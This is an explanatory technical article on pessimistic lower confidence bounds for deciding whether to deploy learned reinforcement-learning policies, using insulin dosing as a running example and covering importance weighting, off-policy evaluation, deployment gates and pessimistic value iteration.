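# Pessimistic confidence bounds for deploying learned agents in high-stakes settings

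## What a lower bound does in a deployment decision

A pessimistic confidence bound is a number, computed from data, that a decision rule's true performance very probably meets or exceeds. Engineers use such bounds to decide whether a learned rule, such as one for dosing a drug or steering a robot, is good enough to deploy. The bound is lower than the best estimate of performance, and the gap grows as the evidence gets weaker. The method comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions over time to collect reward. Its guarantees rest on statistical theorems about how far an average can differ from the true value.

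### A dosing rule and its record

People with type 1 diabetes inject insulin before meals and use a "bolus calculator" to work out the dose. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, and too much can lower it enough to cause confusion, coma or death. In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019) used this task to test learning algorithms that limit harm, with a simulated metabolism in place of a patient.

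In a simple version of the task, the *state* at each meal is the current blood sugar and the carbohydrate about to be eaten. The calculator uses the state to choose an *action*, the dose, and a *reward* scores the result. The *policy* π is the rule, possibly random, for choosing an action in each state. A *trajectory* is one day's sequence of states, actions and rewards, and the *horizon* H is the number of decisions in it, which is three for a day with three meals. The *return* is the sum of the day's rewards, and the *value* V(π) is the average return that π would produce in this patient.

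It helps to rescale returns to run from 0 to 1 by subtracting the lowest possible total and dividing by the difference between the highest and lowest. The crudest such scale gives a day 1 if blood sugar stayed in a safe range and 0 if it did not, so the policy's value is the long-run share of days in that range. Because the value is an average, a policy can score well and still produce some terrible days. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues therefore put their guarantee on a separate score for low blood sugar, which penalizes dangerous lows especially heavily. That score is still an average, so the guarantee does not rule out individual days with dangerous lows.

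The evidence usually comes from *logged data*, the record left by whatever calculator the patient already uses. That calculator is the *behaviour policy*, and the new one is the *target policy*. Jiang and Xie (2025) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that logged data matters because an algorithm that learns by experiment tries decisions whose effects it does not yet know. This is harmless in a simulator but can seriously harm a patient, and accurate simulators of human beings are hard to build. Where the two policies differ, the analyst has to reweight each recorded trajectory by how much more likely the target policy was to produce it than the behaviour policy. The arithmetic below avoids that step because it assumes each candidate has some trial days of its own.

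### What the probability refers to

A *lower confidence bound* L(π) is a number, computed from data, that exceeds the policy's true value V(π) with probability at most δ. The bound is one-sided, meaning it limits how bad the policy may be but not how good. A common choice is δ = 0.05, which gives a 95% bound.

That probability is over possible datasets, because the policy's true value is fixed, though unknown, and only the days included in the record vary. If someone repeatedly gathered a fresh record of the same size and recomputed L each time, at least 95% of the results would lie at or below V(π). Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues state their guarantee this way, with the dataset as the only source of randomness. For any single record, we cannot tell from that record whether the bound lies below the true value. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) also warn in *High Confidence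 Policy Improvement* that calling a policy "safe" in this sense describes our belief about it given the data, and that the policy may still be bad.

Hoeffding's inequality turns the definition into arithmetic. Take n independent returns between 0 and 1 that share the expected value V, and call their average x̄. The chance that x̄ overshoots V by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). Setting that chance equal to δ and solving for t gives the amount to subtract:

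L = x̄ − √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) gives the inequality in this one-sided form, with the square root multiplied by b for returns that can be as large as b instead of 1. The returns must be independent and have known limits, but their distribution can have any shape. This makes the inequality widely usable but also rather loose.

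Suppose a clinic is choosing between two settings of the calculator. Option A gave a good day in 3 of 3 trials, and option B in 70 of 100. With δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3.00, so the amount to subtract is √(3.00/6) ≈ 0.71 for A and √(3.00/200) ≈ 0.12 for B. Adding the same amounts gives the upper bounds.

| | Good days | Average | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 (1.71 before the cut-off at 1) |
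| Option B | 70 of 100 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.82 |

A has the higher average and upper bound, but B has a much higher lower bound. If the calculator now in use gives a good day 55% of the time, that figure is the *baseline*, and only B's lower bound exceeds it.

A's lower bound is low mainly because A has only three trials, and the looseness of the inequality contributes little. Even an exact calculation for successes and failures puts the bound at 0.37, because a setting that works on only 37% of days will still produce three good days in a row about one time in twenty. The calculation can also start from a required level and give a confidence. A setting worth 0.55 or less would produce a record as good as B's with probability at most exp(−4.5), or about 1%. For A, the corresponding limit is 30%.

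### Adding the uncertainty or subtracting it

Picking the option with the best average is risky when some options have been tried only a few times. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, describe a case in which the best action always gives a reward of 1/2 and every other action gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If the log contains a single try of one inferior action, and that try happened to give 1, the inferior action has a perfect average and is chosen. More data on the best action does not fix this. They prove that such failures can lose a constant amount of reward on average, even when the best action makes up more than nine-tenths of a log of 500 or more records. They propose subtracting from each average a penalty that shrinks as the number of tries grows, then choosing the action with the highest result.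 Ranking actions by a lower bound in this way is called *pessimism*.

An agent that can keep experimenting has good reason to do the opposite. The upper confidence bound algorithm picks the option with the highest upper bound, and *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) presents it as the standard case of "optimism in the face of uncertainty". In the example it would try A. If A is as good as it looks, the agent has found something better than B. If A is mediocre, the agent has a few extra bad days but learns from them. For instance, 10 good days in the next 20 would take A's record to 13 of 23 and pull its upper bound just under B's, so the agent would switch to B.

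A clinic that must choose once, before deployment, cannot correct its choice this way. Trying A to learn about it is pointless if nobody will revise the choice, and if A is a poor choice, patients are harmed for as long as it stays in use. *Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes the same distinction, assigning lower bounds to high-stakes settings and fixed logs, and upper bounds to balancing exploration against exploitation.

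Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025), in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, show that when a learner starts with a log, the choice between acting on lower bounds (pessimism) and upper bounds (optimism) depends on how many rounds it will then act. If the log covers every option but one and the learner has a single round, an optimistic learner will use it to try the unexplored option, even when good ones are already known. Pessimism fails over long periods because the learner may never try a good option that the log neglects. They propose an algorithm that moves from one rule towards the other, and prove that it does nearly as well as the better of the two at any point in time.

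Having fixed data does not by itself make pessimism the mathematically best choice. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compares rules that score each option by x̄ + α/√n, where x̄ is the option's average observed reward and n is the number of times it was tried. A negative α gives pessimism, a positive α gives optimism, and α = 0 picks the option with the best average. The paper measures each rule by its regret, the expected shortfall of the chosen option against the best one available. In the worst case over all environments, every rule with an α of suitable size is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The least-tried option limits them all, because it could be either the best or the worst.

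The rules perform differently in particular environments. Pessimism does well if at least one good option has a long record. Optimism needs long records on the bad options, which is a harder condition to meet. When Xiao and colleagues drew at random which m of k options had long records, the regret guarantee for pessimism beat the one for optimism with probability at least 1 − m!(k−m)!/k!. This bound is 1/2 when one of two options has a long record and over 99% when three of ten do. The result compares guarantees rather than regret itself, although their simulations agreed with it.

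The clinic also wants to limit the chance of falling below the 55% the patient already has, and low regret doesn't do that. It only means that a rule comes close to the best option on average. A lower bound is the natural tool for the clinic's purpose, regardless of how the rules compare on worst-case regret.

### A test for a finished policy, and a target for learning

Lower bounds have two uses. A *deployment gate* computes L(π) for a finished policy and deploys it only if L(π) reaches the baseline. The test is the same whether a doctor wrote the policy or a neural network learned it. A learning algorithm can also search through many policies for the one with the highest L(π). In problems with many steps, the algorithm usually subtracts its penalties within the calculation of long-run value instead of once at the end.

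A gate compares the bound with an outside standard, so the number itself must be right. A search mainly needs to rank the options correctly, so a bound that was too low by the same amount for every option would do no harm. A search also always returns an option, however poor. If the clinic had only option A and another option tried twice, maximising the lower bound would still return one of them, even though it would be far below the baseline. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, surveys a different kind of theorem, which guarantees that a learned policy comes within ε of the best possible one with probability at least 1 − δ. For practical use, Steier recommends gating deployment on how well the data cover the target policy, and not deploying where coverage is poor.

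Using the same dataset to search for a policy and to test it makes a bad policy more likely to pass. The search favours policies whose estimated performance is too high by chance, and a test on the same data repeats the error. Even with only two policies, each tested at level δ, the chance that at least one wrongly passes can reach 2δ. One remedy is to divide δ among all the comparisons in advance. Halving δ for each of the two calculator settings lowers B's bound from 0.578 to 0.564, which is still above 0.55. With thousands of candidates, the correction lowers the bounds further. In their policy-improvement paper, Thomas and colleagues instead use a fifth of the trajectories to find a single candidate and test it once on the rest. Their method returns "No Solution Found" if the bound falls short.

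The chance of a false pass rises again when the whole procedure is repeated as new data arrive. The paper originally stated that the chance of at least one false pass over k rounds was at most 2δ. Thomas (2017) corrected this bound to kδ in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*. For ten rounds at δ = 0.05, the bound is therefore 50% rather than 10%.

### Two ways to be wrong

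A gate can err by deploying a policy whose true value is below the baseline (a *false deployment*) or by rejecting a policy that would have been an improvement. The guarantee covers only false deployments, so a gate that rejected every policy would satisfy it.

How often a good policy gets through depends on δ, on the number of trials and on how much better the policy really is. Take a setting that gives a good day 65% of the time, against the baseline of 55%. The binomial distribution gives its chance of passing the Hoeffding gate:

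| δ | 100 trials | 400 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 63% | 99% |
| 0.05 | 30% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 12% | 84% |

At the usual δ of 0.05, a clinic with 100 trials would reject a real improvement of ten percentage points about seven times in ten. More data help far more than a looser δ does, and tightening δ from 0.05 to 0.005 takes only about 77% more trials to keep the same penalty. Small improvements need the most trials. A policy that beats the baseline by 0.10 needs about 150 trials for a roughly even chance of passing at δ = 0.05, and one that beats it by 0.01 needs about 15,000.

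Part of this caution comes from the inequality being loose. A setting worth exactly 0.55 would pass the 100-trial gate in about 0.6% of records, although the guarantee allows 5%. A tighter bound could bring that rate closer to 5% and let more good policies through.

δ limits the probability that a candidate below the baseline passes the gate. The share of deployed policies that are below the baseline can be much larger, because it also depends on the quality of the candidates. Suppose 900 of 1,000 candidates fall below the baseline and the other 100 are worth 0.65. With 100 trials each and δ = 0.05, about 30 of the good candidates pass, while the guarantee allows up to 45 of the bad ones to pass on average. Hoeffding's bound is loose enough to keep the actual number of bad ones to about five at most, but a bound with an error rate of exactly δ could meet the guarantee even if most of the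 deployed policies were bad.

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues tracked both errors in their insulin simulations as the amount of data grew. In 200 trials, their algorithm never switched to a policy that made low blood sugar more common, but it needed one to five months of daily records before it could improve on its initial policy.

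## Proofs that bound a policy's value from logged data

A new target policy usually has no trial days of its own, so the bound has to come from days when the behaviour policy chose the doses. A proof has to convert each logged return into an estimate of the target policy's value, then limit how far the average of those estimates can be from the true value.

### Reweighting a logged trajectory

Write π_b for the behaviour policy and π for the target policy. The probability of a trajectory τ is a long product. Some of its factors are the policy's probabilities of choosing each action, and the rest are the environment's probabilities of producing each state and reward. Both policies face the same environment, so its factors cancel when we divide the probability of τ under π by its probability under π_b. What remains is the *importance weight*:

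w(τ) = [π(a₁|s₁) / π_b(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π(a_H|s_H) / π_b(a_H|s_H)]

The analyst needs to know how likely the behaviour policy was to choose each logged action, but does not need a model of the patient's metabolism.

Multiplying a trajectory's return by its weight gives the importance-weighted return, X = w(τ)R(τ). Its expected value under the behaviour policy is

E[X] = Σ P(τ|π_b) × [P(τ|π) / P(τ|π_b)] × R(τ) = Σ P(τ|π) R(τ) = V(π)

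so X is an unbiased estimate of the target policy's value. The sum covers only trajectories that π_b can produce. If π sometimes takes actions that π_b never takes, part of V(π) is missing. Returns scaled to run from 0 to 1 cannot be negative, so the missing part can only make the estimate too low on average. In their paper on off-policy evaluation, Thomas and colleagues use this fact to show that a lower bound stays valid despite such gaps, although it becomes more cautious.

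Suppose the old calculator picks one of two doses with equal probability at each of three daily meals, and the new one always gives the larger dose. A day on which the old calculator gave the larger dose all three times, which happens on average one day in eight, gets a weight of 2³ = 8. All other days get a weight of 0.

### Weights that multiply at every step

With 20 decisions instead of three, the behaviour policy produces a trajectory that matches the target policy throughout about once in a million tries, so each match has a weight of 2²⁰, or about a million. A log of 100,000 trajectories has roughly a 9% chance of containing a match. Otherwise the estimate is exactly zero, even if the target policy is perfect. When a match appears, the estimate is at least ten times that trajectory's return, although no policy can be worth more than 1. The estimator is unbiased only in the sense that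 these errors cancel over many logs, and the clinic has just one.

A smaller change of policy keeps the weights much smaller. If the target policy picks the larger dose 60% of the time instead of always, no weight over 20 steps can exceed 1.2²⁰, or about 38. Dividing the number of trajectories by the average squared weight gives a rough *effective sample size*, the number of direct trials that would be about as informative. The average squared weight is about 2.2 for this milder policy and 2²⁰ for the deterministic one. The log of 100,000 trajectories is therefore roughly equivalent to 46,000 direct trials of the milder policy, or a tenth of one trial of the deterministic policy.

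*Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, 2015) gives an example with 100 steps and four possible moves on a simulated grid. The behaviour policy chose moves at random. Over 500,000 trajectories, the average weighted return matched the target policy's true value of 0.900 to three decimal places. Yet about 70% of the individual weighted returns were close to zero, the largest was 68, and the largest possible was nearly 10⁶⁰.

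The *per-decision* method weights each reward separately, multiplying it by only the probability ratios up to that step. This helps because a reward depends only on the actions taken before it. On the same grid data, the method gave the same average, and individual estimates ranged only from about 0.8 to 1.6. But the largest possible value was still about 10⁵⁸, so a bound that depends on it barely improves.

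### Cutting off the tail

Thomas and colleagues' off-policy evaluation paper shows how much this matters on a simplified version of "mountain car", a standard simulated problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They took 100,000 trajectories of 20 steps from a mediocre behaviour policy and evaluated a somewhat different target policy. The average weighted return was 0.191. The largest observed was about 316, and the largest possible was in the billions. (The text of the paper puts it at about 10^9.4, while its published bounds correspond to about 10^9.2.)

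Hoeffding's penalty is b√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), where b is the largest possible value. Here the penalty is nearly six million, and reducing it to 0.1 would require more than 10²⁰ trajectories.

The *empirical Bernstein* inequality replaces much of this worst case with the variance s² observed in the data:

L = X̄ − √( 2s² ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7b ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

The largest possible value now appears only in the last term, which shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n. With b in the billions, that term is still about 130,000.

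Anderson's inequality uses the sorted sample instead of b. Because the log may over-represent high returns, the inequality in effect sets the top fraction √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of them to zero. For 100,000 trajectories that fraction is 0.43%, or about 430 trajectories. The resulting bound is 0.055, so those trajectories accounted for roughly 70% of the original average. The inequality requires every trajectory to come from the same distribution, so it can't be applied to a log collected under several behaviour policies.

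Theorem 1 of the paper combines the advantages of the last two methods. Its proof has three steps:

1. Choose a cut-off c and replace every weighted return above it with c, so that Y = min(X, c). This can only lower the expected value, so E[Y] ≤ V(π), and any lower bound on E[Y] is also a lower bound on V(π).
2. Divide by c, which puts every value between 0 and 1, and apply the empirical Bernstein inequality. Multiplying back by c gives the formula above with Y in place of X and c in place of b.
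3. Choose c without looking at the data used for the bound. The paper sets aside a twentieth of the trajectories, finds the cut-off that they predict will give the highest bound, and computes the bound itself on the other nineteen-twentieths.

The first step, capping values at c, works because a lower bound can underestimate the policy's value and still be valid. Lowering c reduces the penalty for range but discards more of the real value. In the mountain-car data, the best cut-off was around 100, where the range penalty is about 0.009. A poor choice of c loosens the bound but does not invalidate it, as long as c is fixed in advance. The full theorem also allows a different cut-off for each trajectory, so it can combine data from several behaviour policies.

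| Method | What the bound depends on | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Average and largest possible value | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | Average, variance and largest possible value | −129,703 |
| Anderson | Every observed value | 0.055 |
| Theorem 1 | Average and variance after the cut-off, and the cut-off | 0.154 |

The first two bounds are useless because the value was already known to be at least 0. The bound from Theorem 1 is about four-fifths of the estimate, but confirming a small improvement with it still takes a great deal of data. In a simulator built from a large company's website, the current advertising policy produced 0.0765 clicks per trajectory and a new one produced 0.086. Showing at 95% confidence that the new policy was better took 2 million trajectories.

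Another way to control the tail is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of trajectories. This *self-normalised* estimate always lies between 0 and 1, but it is biased. With a single trajectory, the weight cancels and the estimate is the return that the behaviour policy obtained. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2021) proves a lower bound that corrects for this bias. The bound subtracts a penalty for random error from the estimate, multiplies the result by a factor that equals 1 when the two policies coincide and falls as they diverge, and then subtracts a small penalty for the randomness of the cases in the log. The proof applies to *contextual bandits*, problems with a single decision per case, and only where exactly one action in each case earns a reward. It therefore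 does not cover the 20-step problems where the tail is worst.

### Testing a single candidate

All these bounds hold for a policy chosen independently of the data. The policy-improvement paper by Thomas and colleagues meets that condition by splitting the log, as described earlier. The search for a candidate policy doesn't use the test data, so the candidate is independent of them. A candidate worse than the baseline is deployed only if its lower bound reaches the baseline. The bound would then exceed the candidate's true value, which happens with probability at most δ.

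This argument holds for any search method. A poor search only makes "No Solution Found" more common, in which case the clinic keeps its current calculator. This outcome is correct under the guarantee, and it is often the only justified one when there is little data.

The search should still favor policies that are likely to pass the later test. The paper's algorithm uses the training data to predict the lower bound each policy would receive in that test. It then picks the policy with the highest estimated value among those predicted to pass, or the one with the highest predicted bound if none are.

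With few trajectories, this search tends to find policies that look excellent on the training data but then fail the test. The paper's remedy is a mixture that follows the new policy with probability α and the initial policy otherwise, with α chosen by cross-validation on the training data. Mixing also reduces the largest weights. If the initial policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, a mixture with α = 0.2 can choose either action at most 60% of the time. This is the milder policy described above, whose largest weight is 38 instead of a million.

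### Many candidates and repeated tests

With k bad policies, the limit on the chance of a false pass rises from 2δ to kδ. This *union bound* holds however the tests depend on one another. The actual chance can still be high when the tests are independent. For 20 independent tests, each with an error rate of exactly 5%, the bound is 100% and the chance of at least one false pass is 64%.

Dividing δ among the candidates replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(k/δ) in Hoeffding's inequality, so a thousand candidates at δ = 0.05 make the penalty about 82% larger. That increase may be acceptable when choosing among a thousand dosing rules. Dividing δ does not work directly for a neural network, whose adjustable parameters define infinitely many policies.

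Repeating the whole procedure raises the same problem, and reusing old test data adds another. Thomas and colleagues describe a version of their algorithm that keeps all earlier test trajectories, so each test uses more data than the last. But the earlier test results influence which policies run, what data they collect and which candidate comes next. The candidate is then no longer independent of its test data, so the guarantee holds only until the first change of policy. They recommend this version anyway because they expect the exact bound to be cautious enough to outweigh the error, which is a reasonable engineering judgement.

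### Exact and approximate bounds

Because the exact bound is cautious, many users have turned to approximate methods. Student's t-test assumes that the average of the weighted returns is normally distributed, and subtracts t × s/√n from that average, where t is about 1.65 for a large sample at δ = 0.05. The *bootstrap* draws thousands of new samples with replacement from the observed returns and uses the spread of their averages. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that use such approximations "semi-safe". In their experiments, the exact method needed 400 to 900 mountain-car trajectories to find an improvement, while the bootstrap could support one with as few as 50.

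Both approximations become accurate as the sample grows, but neither limits the error at a given sample size. A sample that misses the rare large weights gives an average and a variance that are both too low. For returns between 0 and 1, the low average usually keeps the lower bound below the policy's true value.

That protection disappears if the scores are negative. Suppose a severe low scores −1 and any other outcome scores 0, and the target policy always gives a dose that the log contains once in a thousand cases. A log of 500 single-dose records has a 61% chance of containing no such case. If it contains none, every weighted score and the variance are 0, so the t-test gives a lower bound of 0, the best possible score. The gate would approve a policy about which the log contains no information. If a severe low instead scores 0 and any other outcome scores 1, the same log still gives an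 estimate of 0, but that is now the worst possible score. Theorem 1 requires nonnegative weighted returns, which excludes the first scale.

Thomas notes in the dissertation that bootstrapping a self-normalised estimate carries a different risk. If the target policy is worse than the behaviour policy, the result may be a lower bound on the behaviour policy's value rather than the target policy's. This matters little when the baseline is the behaviour policy's own value, because a valid lower bound on that value will rarely exceed it. The risk is serious when the baseline is lower, because the bound may then exceed the baseline even if the target policy's value does not.

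### What the gate compares

The simplest gate compares L(π) with a fixed number. Thomas and colleagues set that number to an estimate of the initial policy's value. The guarantee is then relative to the estimate, so if the estimate is too low, a policy worse than the initial one can pass with probability greater than δ.

A gate can instead bound the difference between the two policies' values. If the current policy π_b collected the log, each trajectory τ gives an estimate w(τ)R(τ) − R(τ) of V(π) − V(π_b), and the new policy π passes if the lower bound on the average difference is above zero. When both policies give the same probabilities to the actions in a trajectory, its weight w(τ) is 1 and its estimate is zero, so it adds no noise.

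*Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2020) uses a stricter rule for systems such as search engines. Its algorithm deploys a new policy when the lower bound on that policy's value reaches the upper bound on the current policy's value. Either bound can fail, so the probability of error is at most 2δ.

The choice of rule greatly affects how much data a gate needs. Take a problem with one decision per case, in which half of all rewards are 1 and the rest 0. The current policy tosses a coin between two actions in a tenth of cases and otherwise does what the target policy would do. The standard deviation per record is then about 0.55 for the target policy's weighted reward, 0.50 for the current policy's reward and 0.22 for the difference. If penalties are proportional to these figures, the rules compare as follows:

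| Gate rule | Limit on false deployments | Data needed to detect the same small improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound on the difference is above zero | δ | 1 |
| Lower bound reaches a fixed baseline | δ, if the baseline is correct | 6 times as much |
| New policy's lower bound reaches old policy's upper bound | 2δ | 22 times as much |

The difference rule's advantage shrinks as the policies diverge. It is usually the best choice for a clinic replacing its own calculator, because it directly tests whether patients will do better than they do now.

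In tests by Jagerman and colleagues with almost random simulated clicks, the strictest rule never allowed a new policy to be deployed on two of three search datasets, although methods without such a rule still improved there. The safety proof covers any single round, but the algorithm checks its rule at every round, and some experiments ran for a million rounds. The proof also applies a bound for a fixed policy to one trained on the same log. The experiments had no bad deployments, but because of these two gaps the theorem does not guarantee that result, which is evidence only about the datasets tested.

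### Bounds that hold throughout monitoring

The guarantee of an ordinary 95% lower bound covers only one sample size chosen in advance, so it does not justify checking the bound as data arrive and deploying the policy as soon as the bound crosses the baseline. The chance that the bound has exceeded the policy's true value at least once grows with each check. If the penalty shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, this will almost surely happen at some point.

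A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals with a probability of at most α that any of them ever excludes the true value. Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021), in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*, construct one for contextual bandits by imagining a gambler who bets against a claim. Suppose the claim is that the new policy beats the current one by exactly v. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1, and each record, with weight w and reward r, multiplies it by

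1 + λ₁(w − 1) + λ₂(wr − r − v)

The gambler chooses the stakes λ₁ and λ₂ before seeing the record, and keeps them small enough that wealth cannot become negative. If the claim is true, both bracketed terms average zero, because the weight averages 1 and wr − r averages the true difference. Expected wealth then stays at 1 under any betting strategy.

If a gambler starts a fair game with wealth 1 and stops on first reaching 1/α, expected wealth at that point is still at most 1, so the chance of ever reaching 1/α is at most α. This result, known as Ville's inequality, covers all sample sizes at once. At α = 0.05, the analyst can reject any value of v against which the gambler's wealth has ever reached 20. The values not yet rejected form the confidence sequence. Better bets make the sequence narrower, but it remains valid even if the bets are poor.

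The paper's "gated deployment" keeps the current policy running and collecting data while the new one is held back. The analyst deploys the new policy once they can reject every negative difference, and discards it if they can reject every positive difference first. The analyst doesn't have to fix the sample size in advance, and users encounter a worse new policy only if the guarantee fails.

Karampatziakis and colleagues tried this on a handwritten digit recognition task, where the new policy was better by about 0.17. At α = 0.01, the method needed 657 records to clear the new policy for deployment. An A/B test, which assigns users to the two policies at random, needed 440, but half of those users would have received the untested policy. The current policy gave every action a probability of at least 1%, so no weight could exceed 100. The limit would be far higher for weights multiplied over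 20 decisions, a case the paper does not cover.

### Falling back on the baseline, and testing without a split

The difference rule favors policies that make only well-justified changes. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for building such policies when there are two treatments to choose between. The algorithm uses half of its training data to find a set of policies whose estimated values are all close to the best. It lets each of these policies abstain where it disagrees with the policy that has the highest estimated value. It then uses the other half of the data to choose among the abstaining policies, adding a small bonus for each abstention.

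In deployment, the current policy handles every case on which the new one abstains, so those cases contribute nothing to the difference in value between the two policies and add no noise to the test. A larger bonus produces more abstentions, which makes the new policy easier to certify but limits how much it can improve on the current one. Sawarni and colleagues therefore try several bonuses, test the resulting policies on held-out data and return the first whose lower bound on the difference is above zero.

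With k bonuses, each test runs at level δ/k. The experiments used five, which at δ = 0.05 raises the multiplier on the standard error from 1.64 to 2.33 and widens the margin about as much as losing half the test data would. The bound uses a normal approximation, so its guarantee is approximate, like the t-test's, rather than exact, like Theorem 1's. In simulations with at least 1,000 records, the method found improvements more often than either the exact or the t-test version of the 2015 algorithm.

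Splitting the log also has a drawback, because records used for the search cannot be used in the test. *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) uses all the records for both. Its algorithm adds random noise to each policy's lower bound before deciding which policies to keep, to limit how far the search can exploit chance features of individual records. The noise makes the selection *ε-stable*, meaning that replacing any one record changes the probability of any selection by a factor of at most e^ε.

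A stable selection cannot depend much on chance, so the analyst can reuse the data after tightening the error level from α to

α′ = (α − η) exp( −nε²/2 − ε√( n ln(2/η) / 2 ) )

where η is any number between 0 and α. In the paper's experiments ε was 0.1/√n and α was 0.10. With the best choice of η, α′ comes to about 0.081, so the loss is small. The algorithm then computes joint lower bounds for the few policies it kept, with a union bound over those alone. It returns the one with the highest estimated benefit among those that pass, or the current policy if none does.

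Cho and colleagues applied the method to a trial of text-message notifications at a large technology company, with 2,949 candidate policies and about 13,000 records for selection and testing. The method found acceptable policies up to four times as often as the alternatives, including data splitting and a union bound over all the candidates. One version has an exact guarantee at any sample size, and a more powerful version relies on large samples. Both require a finite list of candidates, fixed before anyone looks at the test records, and known action probabilities from a randomised experiment. Both also cover only one decision per person, so neither prevents the weights from growing exponentially with the number of decisions in longer problems.

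## Proofs about learning a policy by maximising a lower bound

Importance weights grow exponentially because the method treats every sequence of actions as a separate case. Jiang and Xie use a problem with one state and two actions to show how wasteful this can be. In the earlier 20-decision example, the log of 100,000 trajectories probably contained no complete match for the target policy, but it would still contain about a million uses of the larger dose. That is plenty to estimate the dose's average reward if the state never changes.

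Some methods assume that the recorded state contains everything about the past that affects what happens next. An analyst can then pool all records of the same state and action, whatever came before them. Pessimistic learning algorithms use this pooling to choose a policy and bound its value in one calculation.

### Working backwards from the last decision

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, analyse an algorithm called *pessimistic value iteration*. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, so the return over H decisions can be as large as H. The algorithm starts at the last decision and works back to the first. When it reaches step h, it has already computed a value V̂ₕ₊₁(s) for being in each state s at the next step, and the value after the last step is zero. It then does four things:

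1. Estimate the *Bellman backup* of each state and action, which is the expected reward now plus the expected value of the next state: Bₕ(s,a) = E[rₕ + V̂ₕ₊₁(sₕ₊₁) | s,a]. Call the estimate B̂ₕ(s,a).
2. Subtract an uncertainty penalty to get Q̂ₕ(s,a) = B̂ₕ(s,a) − Γₕ(s,a), and keep the result between 0 and H − h + 1, the most that the remaining steps can earn.
3. In each state, choose the action with the highest Q̂ₕ.
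4. Set V̂ₕ(s) to that highest value and move one step back.

Suppose a calculator sets the doses for lunch and dinner, and each meal earns 1 if blood sugar then stays in a safe range. Blood sugar before dinner is either normal or high. The log and the penalties might give these figures:

| Situation | Dose | Estimated backup | Penalty Γ | Pessimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner, normal | Usual | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
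| Dinner, normal | Larger | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Dinner, high | Usual | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Dinner, high | Larger | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Lunch | Usual | 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 1.37 | 0.07 | 1.30 |
| Lunch | Larger | 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 1.51 | 0.30 | 1.21 |

The algorithm gives the usual dose at lunch, and gives the larger dose at dinner only when blood sugar is high. Without the penalties, it would always give the larger dose and predict 1.70 good meals a day.

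### When a penalty is valid

The penalty Γ is valid if, with probability at least 1 − δ over possible logs,

|B̂ₕ(s,a) − Bₕ(s,a)| ≤ Γₕ(s,a) for every state s, action a and step h at once.

The condition limits the error of each one-step prediction. It does not mention any policy's value, which the proof derives from it later.

The only assumption Jin and colleagues need about how the data arose is that, given the current state and action, the logged reward and next state follow the same probabilities as in the environment where the policy will run. The logged actions can come from any source, including an algorithm that kept changing its policy as it learned. Unlike importance weighting, the method therefore doesn't require the analyst to know the behaviour policy's action probabilities. The assumption fails if, for example, doctors adjusted doses in response to symptoms that affected the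 outcome but weren't logged.

### Where a learned policy loses value

Let ιₕ(s,a) = Bₕ(s,a) − Q̂ₕ(s,a), the amount by which the computed value falls short of the true backup. Write E_π for an average over the trajectories that policy π produces. Jin and colleagues show that the gap between the best policy π* and the learned policy π̂, from any starting state, is exactly the sum of three parts:

| Part | Formula | With a valid penalty |
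|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −Σₕ E_π̂[ιₕ] | At most 0 |
| Intrinsic uncertainty | Σₕ E_π*[ιₕ] | At most 2 Σₕ E_π*[Γₕ] |
| Optimisation error | Σₕ E_π*[Q̂ₕ(sₕ,π*) − Q̂ₕ(sₕ,π̂)] | At most 0 |

*Spurious correlation* is the hardest part to control, because the learned policy and the errors come from the same log. If the policy were independent of the errors, unbiased errors would average to zero along its path. But a policy that maximises estimated value favours actions whose estimates happen to be too high. With 100 worthless actions, each tried once, the one with the highest estimate appears to be worth about 2.5 standard deviations more than it is.

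When the pessimism penalty Γₕ is valid, B̂ₕ − Γₕ never exceeds Bₕ, so ιₕ is never negative and its average along the learned policy's path cannot add to the loss. The optimisation error cannot add to the loss either, because π̂ always picks the action with the highest Q̂ₕ.

That leaves *intrinsic uncertainty*, the shortfall along the best policy's path. At any state and action, the estimate can be too low by up to Γₕ and the algorithm subtracts up to another Γₕ, so ιₕ is at most 2Γₕ. The main theorem follows:

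V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ 2 Σₕ E_π*[Γₕ(sₕ,aₕ)]

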